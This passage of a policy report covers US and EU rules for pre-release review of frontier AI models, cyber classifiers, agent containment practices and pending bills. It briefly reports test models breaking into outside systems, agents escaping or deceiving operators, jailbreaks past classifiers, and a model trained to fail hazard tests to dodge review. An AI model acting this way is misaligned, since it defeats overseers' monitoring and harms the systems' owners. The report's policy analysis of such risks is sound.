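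In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. No clause limits how long the partner stage may last. Under the order, a developer that hands over a model on 1 March could release it to partners on 31 March and to the public in April or in September.

Trump nearly signed a stricter version of the order. A draft that Politico published on 22 May gave the government 90 days, but he put off signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to PPC Land. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a lobbying firm. BGR found one other notable change, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed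 the signed order as an important step, Fortune (2026) reported.

The order also rules out using section 3 to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the export control authority that Lutnick used against Fable 5.

Section 3 does not mention classifiers, jailbreaks or refusals. If two models have the same hacking ability, both are covered, even if one has excellent safeguards and the other has none. Ignoring safeguards is sensible when deciding which models to examine, because attackers may get past them and a developer may later loosen them. But the order contains no second test for deciding whether a covered model is ready for release. In practice, the closest substitute may be discussions with developers. The Congressional Research Service's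 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results, training data and model design.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. The order had directed them to design it "with AI developers", but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when they arrived at the White House for a briefing on 4 August. Nvidia and Microsoft reportedly attended too.

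The White House did not publish the framework then, and it was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It seems to have remained confidential as of early December. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place.

Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people who described the briefing to reporters. Ramkumar (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability, as measured by benchmarks. His sources thought this would include the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not those from Meta or SpaceX. They also warned that a developer and the White House could interpret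 "state-of-the-art" differently.

"State-of-the-art" could mean a threshold that rises as the best model improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model solves 70 of 100 hacking tasks and two others solve 65 and 45. A fixed threshold of 40 would cover all three, while a rule that covers any model within ten tasks of the best would leave out the weakest. If the best model solves 95 a year later, a new model that solves 70 would be exempt under the moving rule, even though it hacks as well as the model that officials most wanted to examine the year before.

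The moving rule has the same rationale as the capability-gain axis on the jailbreak scales. If attackers can already use several models that solve 70 tasks, one more adds little. But this assumes attackers have access to those models. If the developers kept them behind strong classifiers, the first unprotected model at that level could add a great deal, and nobody would have reviewed it.

The exemption for open models is harder to justify on security grounds. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, so a review could prevent harm only before release. The likely reason for the exemption is competition with China, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek release open models without US government approval, so a review would delay only their American rivals. That delay would be just as much of a disadvantage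 for developers of closed models, which the framework does cover.

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. Those companies may also not feel free to decline. Ramkumar reports that executives thought skipping the review would be risky, particularly if somebody later found a safety problem. The Congressional Research Service sees the opposite danger, that a major developer will decline to take part and leave a gap. After what happened to Fable 5, pressure to take part seems the more realistic worry, at least for companies with models near the frontier.

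### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in late June, when the agencies still had five weeks to finish the framework. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, including at White House meetings with its chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that these previews began before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June.

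The next day, The Information published parts of a memo in which Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (*US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners*). The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office also took part in the discussions. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer or that it would start with only about 20 partners (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

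Officials probably had a veto over each partner, which is more than the joint selection that the order describes. Altman's memo describes approval, and TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that he complained on X that he did not "like the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI's public announcement on 26 June used milder language, saying that it was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording could also describe a list that the company chose itself and then shared.

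The partners were all based in the United States, though their overseas employees could also use the model, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*. On the same day, Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of the organisations he allowed back onto Mythos 5. An order two weeks earlier had restricted access by each user's nationality. The administration was now controlling access to both companies' models by organisation, which is much easier for a developer to implement.

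The restricted preview lasted about two weeks. OpenAI said the government supported a wider release unless the additional testing raised concerns. Officials could therefore still have asked for changes to the model's protections, though nothing public suggests that they did. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against sensitive cyber requests and repeated misuse, and spent several weeks attacking its own system, but does not attribute any of this work to the government.

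Access control is itself a safeguard, and here officials decided how strict it should be. Limiting access to 20 trusted companies keeps out nearly every attacker without anyone having to judge whether the classifiers work, but it also keeps out nearly every defender. OpenAI made this objection when it said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It accepted the restriction as the quickest way to a broad release, and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

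### The review of Astra

The framework already existed when OpenAI submitted Astra, but the company's own rules seem to have influenced the safeguards more, or at least more visibly. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required.

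On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the critical threshold, which it defines as the ability to discover new flaws in a wide range of well-protected systems and develop its own attacks on them with little human help, given suitable tools and access. OpenAI planned to restrict the most powerful cyber tools to a limited group. It warned that the safeguards for everyone else would sometimes misclassify legitimate activity as misuse and slow or stop it, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

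Altman described the government's review only in general terms. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) quotes him calling it a "productive process" at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Lutnick was interviewing him, so he would have had reason to be polite. Neither side has published when the review began, how long it took, whether the NSA classed Astra as a covered model, or what officials recommended.

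It is unclear how many changes to Astra's safeguards officials requested, if any. The changes OpenAI announced do not resolve this, because its own framework would have required stronger safeguards even without a federal review. OpenAI was more open in 2025, when it described the weaknesses that British and American testers had found and the fixes it then made. A similar account for Astra could show whether the review changed anything while leaving out every technical detail an attacker might use.

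### Whether the criteria should stay secret

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, but in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) she objects to officials' unlimited discretion. She thinks a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out which models are covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access and why, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn.

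The release of GPT-5.6 shows why the second and third of these matter. OpenAI's rivals could not tell from it when the 30-day period starts or what would justify extending it, and officials published no criteria for approving a customer. De Mooy proposes a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. That would prevent open-ended delays. But if officials found a serious problem on the 29th day, they would need a power that courts would uphold, and courts may not uphold the one Lutnick used against Fable 5.

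Secrecy also affects competition. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The White House had previewed it to selected large companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A small company about to reach the frontier with a closed model loses much more from this than open developers, who lose little if they are exempt anyway. The small company has to decide whether to volunteer for a procedure that only its largest competitors have seen.

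The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself classified. A realistic hacking test may include unpatched flaws, or techniques that the NSA uses against foreign targets. Public test questions also tend to end up in training data, so a model may solve them from memory. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail those tasks. Publishing the tasks would also show foreign governments which kinds of attack American officials know how to test for.

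These arguments apply to the test questions but much less to the threshold. De Mooy points out that export rules have long stated encryption limits in bits, so companies knew their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. The nuclear classifier is another precedent, since the Energy Department's nuclear agency gave Anthropic usable indicators without releasing the knowledge behind them. The June order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

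For AI, the simplest public number is the amount of computation used in training. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of values in the model and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with one trillion values would reach the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The developer can work this out before it starts training, which is the great advantage of the measure. Its weakness, as De Mooy says, is that a company can stay below the line and then improve the model with cheaper methods after the main training run. She would use a public number only as a first screen, alongside tests of what the model can do.

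Officials could also publish a threshold in words. OpenAI defines critical capability in one sentence, without revealing anything about its tests. People would argue over what counts as a well-protected system, but they would know the rule.

A developer could tell from a published threshold whether to expect a review, but not how good its classifier has to be to pass one. De Mooy's proposals cover this indirectly, because she wants officials to choose from a fixed set of outcomes, including release with conditions, and to justify their choice in writing against published standards. Someone would first have to write those standards for cyber safeguards.

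### Ten practices for training and testing agents

The federal government has published much more detailed advice about the period before release. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA recommended ten practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). The subject had become urgent in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

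The practices have five stages, which National Law Review describes in detail.

| Stage | What the agencies recommend, in general terms |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections, and be able to stop them quickly |
| Detect | Monitor the agents and the systems they run on, and attack the monitors to see whether they hold up |
| Respond | Preserve evidence, shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones |
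| Recover | Restart only after checking that containment works |
| Report | Tell affected organisations and the government, and share lessons with other companies |

All ten AI incident response practices are voluntary. NIST's AI centre, now called CAISI, wrote them with the NSA and CISA, and a group within a NIST-run consortium commented on them (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). NIST also plans to update its general guidance on computer security incidents to cover AI, possibly with separate parts for attacks on AI systems and for harm that the systems cause (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

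The agencies name specific controls, as a design standard would, but set no minimum strength for them. They also recommend that a company assess the risks before a training run and start only when its leaders are satisfied, as a process standard typically would. The closest they come to a performance test is in the recovery stage, where a company might replay an incident to check that its new controls would have caught it, which gives a clear result but only for an attack that has already happened.

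The practices apply to "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. These include a breakout during testing, but probably not a jailbreak such as the one Amazon found in Fable 5, because a person is directing the model. The published guidance therefore mostly concerns a different problem from the June dispute. It describes in some detail how the government thinks a developer should contain an agent in a laboratory, but developers have nothing comparable on the classifier that protects a public release.

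Voluntary guidance may still acquire legal weight. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, which could matter in a lawsuit over an escaped agent. This is plausible because a court would have few other official documents to consult when judging reasonable care. The lawyers also expect the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

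### The condition of the testing centre

CAISI has the most experience in the government of attacking safeguards, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but the June order gives it only an indirect role. The NSA's director sets the threshold, and the agencies in charge consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent institute.

The centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was filling in. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted in July that it did not make clear what resources the agencies would have to build the benchmark.

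Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, De Mooy writes. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The centre helped to write the October practices, but outsiders no longer see its findings on particular models. This matters for the Fable 5 case because the official who defended the order to Congress pointed to the centre when asked who had evaluated the risks.

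Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps a larger budget. Both could happen, since a finding might sooner reach the people who decide on a release, and the public might never learn that they had overruled it. Regular publication would make such overruling easier to detect, so the arrangement is more worrying now than it would have been a year earlier.

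Money and independence would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test whether an agent acts safely. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake along the way. Testing a classifier is simpler in this respect, because the tester can usually see whether the model gave the dangerous answer.

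### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, under which he asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor their compliance.

The US administration set some deadlines on 3 December, when members of its AI task force met the companies that had signed the AI accord. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce internal controls by 31 December 2026. These controls should ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies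 committed to having minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

The companies thus have to hire their auditors up to a month before their standards are due. This order is practical because an experienced auditor could help write a standard that can be checked. But the standards are internal, so each company may set its own. If one company requires its monitors to catch 99% of staged breakouts and another requires only that monitors exist, both could receive a clean audit report.

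The auditors' independence is also uncertain. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or choose not to use them at all. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but they apply accounting rules that those companies did not write, and the law requires the audit. The accord so far has no comparable rules and no legal requirement for audits. The six companies could provide the rules themselves by adopting the October practices as a shared minimum, although the White House does not ask them to in its statement.

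Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role remains for government testing if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outsiders to check them. One answer is that only the government can compare a model's hacking ability with classified knowledge of real attacks, and it can test every company's model the same way. A private auditor would be better placed to check a company's internal controls every week. The White House has not divided the work this way, and neither the June order nor the published terms of the December meeting requires anyone to test whether a public model's classifiers work.

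## American bills and state laws on who sets the safeguards

The binding American rules written specifically for frontier models come from the states. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish or audit safety measures that the developers choose themselves. Several members of Congress have proposed giving the federal government more say, through measures ranging from minimum rules for a developer's safety plan to a review in which the NSA could recommend changes and generally hold up a release until the developer made them. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

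### What the states require

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to put "reasonable safeguards" in place before releasing a model, with outside auditors checking them, so someone would eventually have had to decide whether a particular classifier was reasonable. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee the field. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

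The law he signed a year later, SB 53, avoids that question by letting large developers write their own standards and revise them later. Developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then do what they have published. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, as TechBriefly (2025) reports. The maximum is $1 million per violation.

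New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works in much the same way. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the two laws while they were still bills and found that each would make major developers publish a protocol explaining their risk assessments, mitigations and security measures. It saw the bills partly as a reaction to the fight over SB 1047, since they put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

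Illinois's SB 315 adds annual compliance audits starting in 2028. A company that makes weak commitments and keeps them would probably pass, as it would with the auditors under the September accord. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies designated by the state certify AI models, and its AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state.

None of the three publication and audit laws specifies a classifier or a detection rate, and none requires a state agency to test a model before release. A developer can contest a penalty in court, but the dispute would mostly be about whether it kept its own promises. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless identifies an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that developers write and publish, and the main federal bill builds on the same idea.

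### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under the bill, developers would still publish frameworks, but the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for them, and private firms licensed by the department would judge whether the largest developers' measures are good enough.

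The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, imposes more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it by the time it is released. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a framework and hire an annual compliance auditor. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period need a licensed verifier.

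Commerce would have 180 days to issue its minimum requirements, which must cover how a developer sets risk thresholds, has outsiders assess its mitigations, and decides whether to deploy. These are process standards, but the verifier would apply something closer to a performance standard, because it must judge whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a weaker classifier than a less useful model would need.

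Nobody can measure that balance directly, so each firm applying to be a verifier has to propose its own benchmarks and methods, and Commerce must find them adequate before granting a licence. One firm might propose that experts attack the safeguards for 500 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and another that the safeguards block 99% of a fixed set of prompts. If Commerce licensed both, a developer could hire the firm whose test it expected to pass.

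Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, defends this arrangement in statements collected by Capitol Releases. He argues that rules fixed in law cannot keep up with the technology, but that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" can. The history of Anthropic's classifiers supports his first claim. The second depends heavily on Commerce, which must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and the developer ignored it. But the bill makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so victims could rarely hold a careless verifier to account.

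The government could also test frontier models itself instead of relying on private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories, this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. It also warns that requiring models to pass a CAISI check before release would constrain developers only to the extent that the centre has the staff and tools to keep up.

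Several definitions in the FRONTIER Act would affect classifiers in ways that are easy to miss:

- A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Information from a model does not count towards this if people can get it in similar form elsewhere, but "elsewhere" excludes other foundation models. Anthropic's main defence in June, that weaker models could do the same tasks, would not fit this exemption. It might still help with a separate clause, which covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available".
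- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include stolen model weights, loss of control and actual catastrophic harm, but a jailbreak that nobody has misused would probably not qualify.
- A significant change in how a developer deploys a model triggers a new public report. The examples are releasing the weights, allowing fine-tuning and adding a feature. Loosening a classifier is not among them, so Commerce would have to decide in its regulations whether that counts.
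- A developer may redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from what it publishes, which would probably hide most details of a classifier. Commerce would still receive the full version.

### Emergency orders under the bill

The Commerce Secretary could order a model suspended or restricted after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could depend on whether "specified safeguards or security measures" are present. For example, the Secretary could forbid public access until the developer runs a classifier that stops a particular attack. This is the most direct way the bill lets the government specify a safeguard, and it applies to one developer at a time.

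The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can bring up to ten years in prison.

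Except on constitutional claims, courts could review only final orders. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar provisional order could begin and end before any judge considered it. In other respects Anthropic would have been much better off, because Commerce would have had to state the conditions for lifting the order, describe any fix that would be enough, send Congress a copy within three days, and publish its reasons for ending the restriction.

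The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could still control exports for other reasons, such as foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick cited in his June letter. A court might then have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was also a substantial part of the motive.

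Anthropic's draft bill uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage, and would require Commerce to get a federal judge's order before halting a model. Evaluators would report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval would protect a developer from an order like the one in June, but would cause some delay when the danger is real.

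### The dispute over state law

Most of the opposition to the FRONTIER Act concerns the state powers it would remove. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the Act would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

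The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national framework, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill that way in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a June draft supported by trade groups including the Business Software Alliance. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO were among the critics of the draft's limits on state law, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it displaced so many state laws.

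In September a coalition led by groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Its first request was that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. This goes further than the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private verifiers.

Trahan has moved towards the coalition's position on state law. In November she circulated a summary of a version of the bill that would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

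### Proposals for federal testing standards

In an October framework, Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Commerce Committee in January, proposes that NIST set safety standards for frontier models, including "proportionate safeguards". Government and outside testers would then test the models continuously. An aide suggested that government experts might test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside firms test whether agents deceive their operators (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). The framework lists principles without bill text and leaves enforcement for later negotiation.

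Two proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. One is an outline that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released in November. The other, part of a framework Senator Mark Warner released in July, would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models and would ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). American and British government testers build such software to find jailbreaks, so the ban would need an exception for testing.

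Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release, carried by Targeted News Service, that promises "much-needed oversight" of the most advanced AI development. His September remarks in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) give some idea of what he wants. He favoured a legal requirement for independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. Such a monitor could tell officials that a classifier is weak but might not have the power to make the company replace it.

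Schiff argues for compulsory rules because a company that spends time on safety may fall behind one that does not. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him blaming "too much profit motive" and a global collective action problem. This is a good argument for a common rule, but it doesn't show whether NIST, a verifier or the developer should write it. President Trump prefers voluntary commitments such as the September accord.

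### A required off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act would require one specific safeguard, the ability of a company to stop or shut down its AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. Companies would decide how to engineer the safeguard unless DHS adds detail.

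Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days, and DHS could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Fines would be up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company would presumably challenge an order under the general law on agency decisions.

The bill's coverage is narrow. It applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year, which a brand-new model cannot have done. A covered incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach at Hugging Face that preceded the bill began in a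 test with an unreleased model.

Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would make it a crime for AI company employees to disable technical safeguards. Its drafters would have to distinguish disabling a safeguard from ordinary adjustments, such as Anthropic's decision in September to let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws.

### Review by the NSA and fixed hazard levels

The American AI Security Act would give the government the most say over individual releases. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it and again after substantially modifying it. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.

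The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check a model for capabilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, the developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

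A recommendation could be a design standard ("check the answer together with the question"), a performance standard ("block this class of attack") or a list of approved customers. Whether developers know in advance what the NSA will recommend depends on how much detail Commerce puts in the regulations. Without that detail, they would face much the same uncertainty as under the voluntary June order, but with less freedom to decline.

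Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about the clearances, but capacity could be a problem for the NSA too. If five developers each submitted six models or major updates a year, the agency would have two or three 30-day reviews running on an average day, and more when companies launched at the same time. The deadline prevents an understaffed agency from holding up developers, but it also lets them release models the agency hasn't finished reviewing.

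The scope of "substantial modifications" also matters here. If the phrase excludes classifier changes, a developer could pass with a strict threshold and loosen it a week later. If it includes them, the NSA might have to review every attempt to block fewer harmless requests.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November paper, proposes hazard levels that would make government demands on developers more predictable. A developer could look up the safeguards required at each level before training a model, and officials would find it harder to demand more from a company they disliked. The proposal has no legal force, and models would be difficult to sort into levels. The Energy Department categorises many nuclear facilities by how much radioactive material they hold, which an inspector can measure, but there is no comparable unit for hacking ability.

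### A classifier fails two weeks before launch

In a hypothetical case, a very large developer plans to release a model to the public on 15 March. On 1 March, government testers find a reusable prompt that gets past the developer's cyber classifier, after which the model writes working exploits. The developer thinks the gap is minor and wants to launch on time. The table assumes that each proposal is already fully in force.

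| Regime | What officials could do before 15 March |
|---|---|
| State laws | Warn the developer that launching may break its own published framework |
| FRONTIER Act | Order a new assessment, or block the launch if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Ask a federal judge to block the launch on similar grounds |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Very little, because the model has no revenue and the failure happened in a test |
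| American AI Security Act | Recommend a fix and generally hold the release until the developer makes it |
| Hazard levels | Require a repair if the model's level calls for a classifier that passes this test |

Under the state laws, whether a developer can legally release a model with a known universal jailbreak depends on the wording of its own framework. The release would be a violation if the framework rules it out, but is probably legal if the framework only commits the developer to "consider" test results. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

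The FRONTIER Act's routine procedure would be too slow. Once a verifier decides that its earlier approval no longer holds, it has seven days to report this, and the developer then has 21 days to send Commerce its response and the verifier's opinion of that response. The launch date falls within this period, and the procedure doesn't stop a release, although Commerce's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. An emergency order would be fast enough, but Commerce would need grounds to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A prompt that unlocks attacks on power grids might meet that threshold, but one that exposes a single obscure program would not.

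The American AI Security Act would let officials intervene over a much smaller danger. If the developer had submitted the model on 1 February, the first 30 days of review would end on 3 March, just after the failed test. The NSA could recommend a new classifier at once or extend the review until 2 April. If the NSA hadn't finished by then, the developer could launch with the known weakness, though that would be reckless.

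The answer under the other proposals is not yet clear. Cantwell's framework would treat the failure as a breach of a NIST standard if the standard covered it, but her staff have not settled the consequences. The monitors Schiff described in September could report the failure. Under the current federal arrangements, officials could ask for a delay or try another export control.

### Prospects in December 2026

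In the latest available record, the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the American AI Security Act was before that committee and the Intelligence Committee, and the AI Kill Switch Act was before the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before the new Congress convened on 3 January, when all unpassed bills lapse. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help him if he has to reintroduce the bill.

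Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a mandatory regime and every member voted, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. Some Republicans already sponsor these bills, but voting to override their own president would be a much bigger step. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on the core of a bill, or on whether it should override state law. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November.

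## The European Union's code of practice and its power to order mitigations

The European Union already has a binding law on the risks of frontier models, while Congress was still debating one in December 2026. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate their models, attack them in tests, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission (the EU's executive), and protect the models against theft and misuse. Article 55 of the Act sets out these duties but does not name a classifier or any other safeguard.

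A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet its obligations under the EU AI Act. The code gives eight examples of safeguards but requires none of them. The Commission has had the power to order a developer to add safeguards since 2 August 2026, but had not publicly used it by early December.

### From a risk to a release decision

The code's Safety and Security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Act's definition, which is roughly a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. A developer that signs the code must always examine four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyber attacks,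 and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at hacking. The developer writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to hack into hospitals, then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

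The developer then sorts the risk into tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the current model's abilities. In a standing document called a framework, the developer describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and explains why they would make the risk acceptable. The Commission's AI Office sees the framework unredacted.

The developer decides what counts as acceptable. One company might release a hacking-capable model if experts need 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, while another might accept 4 hours. Neither company would violate the code by its choice of figure alone, though the second would find its choice harder to justify.

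The developer must also include a "safety margin", which in the code means an allowance for error in the risk assessment. The margin has to cover the possibility that tests understated the model's abilities or that users will get around its safeguards, but the code does not specify how large it must be. Anthropic uses the same term differently, for the harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block.

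If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A signatory that found a universal jailbreak two weeks before launch would therefore have to reconsider whether its case for release still held. This is stricter than the American state laws, but the company still makes that judgment itself.

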